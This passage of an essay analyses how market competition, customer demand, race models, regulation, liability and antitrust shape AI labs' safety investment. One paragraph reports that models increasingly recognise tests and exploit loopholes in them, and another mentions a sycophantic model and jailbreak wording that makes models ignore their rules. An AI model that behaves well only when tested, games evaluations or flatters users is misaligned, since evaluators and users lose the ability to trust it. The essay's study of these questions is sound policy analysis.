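Another data firm, Appfigures, put Claude's rise on Saturday at 88%. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that Claude's daily US downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time that day, and that Claude topped Apple's US App Store.

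These percentages make the movement sound larger than it was. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 normally uninstalls the app each day, a 295% rise brings that to about four in 1,000. Some people who uninstalled the app presumably kept using the website. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* puts ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million worldwide after the boycott began.

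Claude also lost its lead in the app store quickly, with 9to5Mac reporting ChatGPT back in first place by mid-March. That June, the research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Claude may still have kept many of the people who tried it in March. Zou's survey can't show how many, because there was no matching survey before the dispute.

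It is unclear whether these users were rewarding safety. Claude was no safer to use on Saturday than it had been on Thursday, and OpenAI's agreement contained limits similar to the ones Anthropic had demanded, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Someone who cared only about the limits therefore had little reason to switch, unless they doubted that OpenAI's limits would hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, encouraged that doubt by calling OpenAI's messaging "safety theater".

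The political stand better explains most of the movement. The praise in the *Inquirer*, from a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, was for a company standing up to the government. But the dispute was partly about safety, since Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to control weapons on its own. The dispute also made the difference between two companies unusually easy to see, because both had to answer the same customer in the same week. Users can evidently respond quickly when a difference is that clear.

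The US government, another customer, responded by telling its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and designating the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

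### What business customers want

Businesses can test a model on their own work before buying it, and they bear the loss when it fails. Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", and that safety research had therefore been useful for selling to them. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic does sell mainly to businesses. In April 2026 it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

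Anthropic gets most of its revenue from a small share of its customers. According to Sacra's summary of the amended prospectus, about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they accounted for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

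These customers can leave, and many pay for what they use and have no multi-year commitment. Sacra writes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and shift work between them when a new model does a task better. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. Customers who adopt new models that quickly can't be waiting for a long safety record. They may be relying on their own tests or on Anthropic's reputation, but the figures fit a market where customers put ability and price first.

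Customers also objected to one of Anthropic's safety measures. The company wanted to keep the prompts and answers from its most capable models to detect misuse, such as a criminal using a customer's stolen password to run cyberattacks. Many businesses didn't want their data on Anthropic's computers. Mowshowitz lists this objection among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

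In September Anthropic announced a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that checks for misuse while the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models without Anthropic keeping their data. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

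Customer pressure probably weakened a safeguard for some weeks, then led Anthropic to build one that better protects customers' privacy. If the new system detects misuse as well as the old one, the pressure improved the product. But customers were complaining about their own secrets, and much of the benefit of catching misuse goes to the people criminals would attack.

Stricter enforcement of its rules would cost Anthropic some revenue, because some of its paying customers break them. Anthropic estimates that customers who were breaking its rules or terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of it to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on Claude's answers.

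### Tsoy's model

Many businesses buy a model to build a product on it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks who pays for safety in that case. His example is a group of travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots use the same company's model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers because its name is on the website.

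The provider first chooses how much safety training to give the model, *n*. It then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency chooses how much training of its own to add, *k*, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *a* is what a sale would cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* measures how much accidents add without extra training. A larger β means that training reduces accidents faster. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data help less than an agency's own.

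If the provider has not already done more, each agency brings the total, *k* + *n*^ρ, up to

*K* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the cost of a unit of the agency's own training and *A* is the profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. An agency with lower costs can take sales from its rivals, which gives it a reason to invest that the agencies as a group don't have.

In the table, β is 1 and the agencies' services are halfway between unrelated and identical. The table shows the amount of safety training behind each product, scaled so that the level two competing agencies choose is 100.

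| Agencies | Level they choose | Level that maximises the industry's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Competing agencies invest more than they would by coordinating to maximise total profit, and the gap widens as their number grows. But each agency invests less as rivals are added, because it spreads the cost over fewer sales. Tsoy assumes at least two agencies, but the same formula gives 108 for a single one. Extra rivals therefore crowd out some safety investment here, as they do in Jo's model of browsers from two firms upward.

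The provider may invest too little for a different reason. Its training helps every agency, but it receives only part of the gain through its fees. When ρ is 0.5 and agencies pay a flat subscription, a provider that gets half of the gain does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. If the agencies add their own training, they make up the difference, so the chatbots are just as safe but the industry spends more than necessary. If they add none, the provider's shortfall makes the chatbots less safe for the public.

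Fees based on use make the provider invest less than subscriptions do, because they discourage agencies from using the model. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage in the first nine months of 2026. (Real usage fees have other effects that the model ignores, such as letting a small customer try a model cheaply.)

Tsoy also extends the model to several competing providers and finds that competition lowers fees but doesn't affect how much providers invest in safety. He gets this result by matching each agency to a provider, perhaps at random, before any investment takes place, so no provider can win customers by being safer. The model therefore leaves out the main way rivalry between labs could help safety, as well as the main way it could hurt, since no provider gains by releasing early.

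The result also depends on the assumptions that the agencies are identical, that no agency gains enough from AI to drive the others out, and that safety training never makes the model less useful. It also depends on the provider suffering no damage to its reputation and not being liable for accidents. Moving some existing liability from agencies to the provider would change nothing, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost.

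Above all, Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and firms pay to prevent these errors because they lose money from them. A travel agency would lose very little if somebody else used the same AI to help make a biological weapon, so it has no reason to pay extra for an AI that refuses. Tsoy's model explains well why businesses pay for reliable chatbots, but it gives no reason to expect them to pay for protection against disasters.

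### Grades for AI companies

Public ratings could help customers see differences in safety without testing the products themselves. The best-known is the AI Safety Index, first published in December 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades companies on areas such as testing, current harms, governance and plans for controlling very capable systems.

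| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

There is little evidence that these grades influenced customers. Anthropic had or shared the best grade in all three editions, but 9to5Mac reports that Claude first entered the American App Store's top ten on 13 February 2026. That followed Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Nine days later Claude had dropped out of the top 20, and it returned only because of the Pentagon dispute.

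It is harder to tell whether the grades influenced the companies. All three improved during 2025, but the institute changed its list of indicators between editions, and laws and public criticism were also pushing companies to publish more. A good grade didn't commit a company to maintaining it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause training two months after receiving its second C+.

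The index also mostly grades a company's policies and disclosures, which few customers ask about, so a parent can't use it to find out which chatbot handles a suicidal teenager best. The Youth AI Safety Institute's ratings of teen safety are closer to what a parent needs, though there is no evidence yet that they affect sales either. A large company choosing a supplier could make more use of the index, for example by requiring a minimum grade in its contracts.

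In July 2025, no company received a grade above D for its plans to keep control of very capable AI, so even a customer who studied every grade could not have found a company that was safe on catastrophic risks.

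## Which lessons carry over to AI labs

The case for applying lessons from browsers, phones and voice assistants to AI labs rests on an analogy. In those markets, competition for users weakened some kinds of safety investment and strengthened others, and the five premises explain much of this pattern. AI labs also compete for users. If the premises hold for them, competition should affect their safety work in the same ways, and measures that improved the older products should also improve AI.

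| Premise | Why AI labs may be similar | Why they may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed pays | Labs time their launches against each other | Users switch easily, and a research lead may matter more |
| Safety costs speed or features | Monitoring uses computing power and interrupts users | Some safety work also makes the product better |
| Users cannot see safety | Few users know even the privacy policy | Labs may not be able to see it either |
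| Faults can be fixed later | A lab can change a hosted model within a day | Nobody can recall published weights or undo some harms |
| Others bear part of the harm | Victims of an attack are often not customers | The worst harms exceed what any company could pay |

AI labs seem to gain less from winning users quickly than browser makers did in the 1990s, because many people already use two AI assistants and can switch easily. That could change as assistants store years of conversations and gain access to people's accounts. But labs also race because, unlike Netscape with its browser, a lab with the best AI can use it to build better AI, so a small lead might grow. Making it easier for users to switch would not slow that race.

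The second premise fits some kinds of AI safety better than others. Encryption slowed Android phones and gave owners no benefit they could notice, but a model that follows its instructions and reports truthfully on its work is a better assistant. Refusing to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, however, sometimes hinders a legitimate biologist, and most of the people it protects are not customers.

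Judging safety from the outside is probably harder for AI models than it was for earlier consumer software. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. With Internet Explorer, there was no concern that the product would behave well only during testing. Published test results are the obvious remedy in a market for lemons, where buyers cannot judge quality, but they are less useful if the product can detect testing.

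### Which faults can wait

OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day. No phone maker can match that speed, so the fourth premise is truer of hosted models than of the older platforms. It is false for a model whose weights a lab has published, because the copies stay on other people's computers. It is also false for harms such as a death or an epidemic.

In an example with invented numbers, a lab has a model ready to release that contains one unknown fault. Three more months of testing would find the fault but cost $50 million in lost sales. The table compares two possible faults that do the same average damage per day. The first does $2 million of damage every day. The second usually does none, but each year it has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of $73 billion.

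| | Steady damage | Small chance of irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage per day | $2 million | $2 million |
| What reveals the fault | Users' complaints, after 10 days | The lab's own research, after 2 years |
| Time to repair it | 1 day | 1 day |
| Average damage before repair | $22 million | About $1.45 billion |
| Cost of testing first | $50 million | $50 million |

Releasing the model and fixing it later is right for the first fault, even if the lab counts all the harm to its users. Testing first would be better only if the fault lasted more than 25 days. For the second fault, testing first is far better.

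If the lab somehow found the second fault after ten days, that fault would also cost only $22 million on average. The main difference is therefore how firms learn of faults. They usually learn from the damage, and with the second fault the first damage is the catastrophe. (The averages also treat a 1% chance of losing $73 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $730 million, which few people would accept if the loss were lives.)

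The lab's own calculation may give a different answer. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the second fault costs it at most about $10 million a year on average. The company would save money by skipping the tests unless it expected the fault to stay hidden for more than five years.

Publishing the weights also changes the answer for the first fault. Suppose the lab releases a corrected version after 11 days and 90% of use moves to it. The old copies still do $200,000 of damage a day, which adds $71 million by the end of the first year, so testing first would have been cheaper. If the fault is a willingness to help with cyberattacks, the people who keep using the old version will be those who want that help.

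Older platforms also had irreversible harms, such as stolen secrets. Delaying a product can do irreversible harm too, if people would have benefited from it. Rare faults sometimes give a warning before they do serious damage, but a lab can't count on getting one. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, did limited damage and led OpenAI to pause.

### Racing to the Precipice

If some safety work has to come before release, a race between labs could determine how much of it they do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team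 values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

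*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams and extra enmity therefore make disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than taking risks.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1, so that losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
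| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge adds danger because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to take risks to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

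*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a simplified race, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices.

AI labs could not easily stay ignorant of each other's progress, because they advertise their test scores to win customers and a joint slowdown would require them to check on one another. Reducing enmity may be more practical. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level general AI first, and to help it instead (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). A lab that meant this would have an enmity level, *e*, near 0.

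One reply to the race model, in the forum discussion *AI arms race*, is that a team may need some safety to build an AI that works at all. The race model also has a single finish line, whereas Anthropic earns most of its revenue from AI models released in the previous six months, and a lab that loses one round can win the next. In this respect the race for users is not much like the race model, though a race to build AI that improves itself might be much closer to it.

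### Models in which safety wins users

In Jo's model of browsers, competition makes firms safer than a monopolist, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, it makes teams less safe. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how safety affects the chance of winning. Jo assumes that users move to the safer browser, but in the AI race model nobody chooses the winner, and safety only slows a team down.

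In the race model, teams choose more safety if cutting it loses them customers. Suppose there are five teams, μ is 2, *e* is 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team that cuts safety loses enough customers to cancel half the advantage it gains, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If the lost customers cancel 60% of the advantage, all five teams choose complete safety.

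*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a game in which customers can punish a careless team only if somebody exposes it. Suppose two teams share a market worth 12 in proportion to their speed, safety precautions cost 1, and a careless team works twice as fast as a careful one. Against a careful rival, a careful team earns 6 − 1 = 5 and an undetected careless one earns 8. If exposed teams earn nothing, a careless team facing a careful rival earns less on average than a careful one would once the chance of exposure passes 37.5%. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless teams risk a setback themselves, which can deter them even without customers to punish them. In Tsoy's model, the firms that deploy the AI likewise bear losses from accidents.

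Both kinds of model can apply to the same lab, for different risks. Wrong answers and leaked files drive customers away, so the models that include users fit these faults better. Customers can't tell which lab's AI is more likely to help cause an epidemic, so precautions against that resemble safety in *Racing to the Precipice*, which has no customers in its model.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the second kind of danger and leaves out customers. In its model, three labs race through the final stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose one research speed to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are not estimates, because they come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The more useful results are that two labs race less hard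 than three, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. Labs are more likely to race when they know a rival is close, but they have no reason to if they already have everything the rival has. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

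### Deadlines, support periods and standards

The table gives the law as of early December 2026.

| Measure | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for publishing flaws | None for AI models, but makers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents to the Commission | No federal rule; California requires a report to the state within 15 days of discovering a critical incident |
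| Support periods | At least five years for most digital products from December 2027, with few duties for purely online services | No general rule |
| Minimum standards | Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks | No federal law; California requires large developers to publish safety policies and follow them |
| Liability | Liability without proof of negligence for defective software sold from 9 December 2026 | Mostly state law, which courts are still applying to AI case by case |
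| Agreements between rivals | Illegal if they restrict competition, with an exception for some that benefit consumers | Possibly illegal whatever their purpose; no exemption for AI safety |

Disclosure deadlines seem to make software vendors write patches sooner, but they are harder to apply to AI. Someone who discovers wording that makes a model ignore its rules can't publish it without giving everyone a working attack. The same wording may work on several labs' models, and there may be no complete fix. A better deadline would require the lab to disclose the kind of fault and what it has done about it. Reports of near misses would be especially useful, since they may be the only warning of a rare catastrophe.

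A stated support period could do harm if it kept an old model in service. OpenAI's customers protested when it withdrew GPT-4o, and a seven-year promise like those for phones would have obliged it to keep offering a model with known faults. A lab could instead promise to monitor and repair its service for as long as customers use it, while remaining free to replace the model. For published weights, the lab could promise only corrected versions and warnings about old ones.

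Minimum standards are better suited to faults that must be caught before release, because they can require testing first. In Tsoy's model they raise safety, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the AI provider out of the market. Gan finds that requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The chance would fall further if labs did not respond by racing faster, so a standard for safety work may also need a limit on speed.

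The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, has no such limit and no penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord includes internal and external audits and that the White House is considering making it legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. New York's garages passed more faulty cars when drivers had more garages to choose from, and AI auditors could be similarly lenient if labs choose them.

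### Liability

Liability deals directly with the fifth premise. In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to test, both tested once they had to pay for more than a third of the harm. The new EU rules could have a similar effect on ordinary faults. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and lost data, but exempt free software developed outside a business. In the US, a federal judge allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed in 2025, but the company settled before trial.

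Liability fails for a rare catastrophe because a company can't pay more than it has. The law could require insurance, so that an insurer with more money at stake would insist on tests. But insurers would struggle to price a danger that has never occurred and might refuse to cover it. Fines for skipping required tests avoid this problem because regulators can impose them before anyone is hurt.

### Agreements between rivals

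Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that safety is a collective action problem, like the earlier example of two labs deciding whether to pause. They expected cooperation to be easier when companies trust each other, share the benefits, lose little if a partner cheats, gain little by cheating, and all suffer if everyone cheats. Inspections would help create several of these conditions, because a company that discovers cheating early can respond before it loses much.

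US law may forbid the kind of agreement between AI labs that is most likely to work. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. A lab that pauses alone breaks no law because it has made no agreement. Formal commitments, inspections and penalties would make a joint pause more credible, but they would also prove that the labs had agreed to it.

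Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that labs pause work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead thinks their plan would be easier to defend if each lab signed a separate contract with a common auditor, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another's products. A court might not accept safety as a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. If Congress required labs to stop at certain levels of capability, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the labs would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

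AI labs already face a lawsuit over a proposal to coordinate on safety. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, though Altman said there was no need to wait for an exemption. Six days later, paying subscribers sued all four companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly reduces the value of their subscriptions.

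The government has shown little sympathy for the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Senators had also tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. The agencies can already review a specific plan in advance, and Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

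A case against European carmakers shows why regulators distrust such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The companies had the technology to do better. An agreement between AI labs could likewise turn a minimum safety standard into the most that any lab does. Labs could reduce this danger by agreeing only on when to stop and leaving each other free to spend more on safety.

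### Would rules protect the largest labs?

Critics of both regulation and antitrust exemptions suspect that the leading labs want protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). When the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a DMV for AI, Amodei replied that a regulation's effect depends on its contents, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies (Fortune).

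The objection is strongest for rules with a fixed cost. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 20% of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and California applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company can still publish the weights of a dangerous model, and an exemption based on revenue alone would cover that company too. The EU instead presumes that a model needs extra safeguards if its training used more than a set amount of computing power.

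Entrenchment might even reduce some dangers. In Gan's paper, labs race less hard when there are fewer of them, but in Jo's paper, a browser maker stops investing in security once it has no rivals left. A rule that drove out small labs might slow a race towards catastrophe while making everyday chatbots worse. Regulators could limit this conflict by applying costly rules only to models capable of severe harm and making it easier for users to move their data between ordinary assistants.
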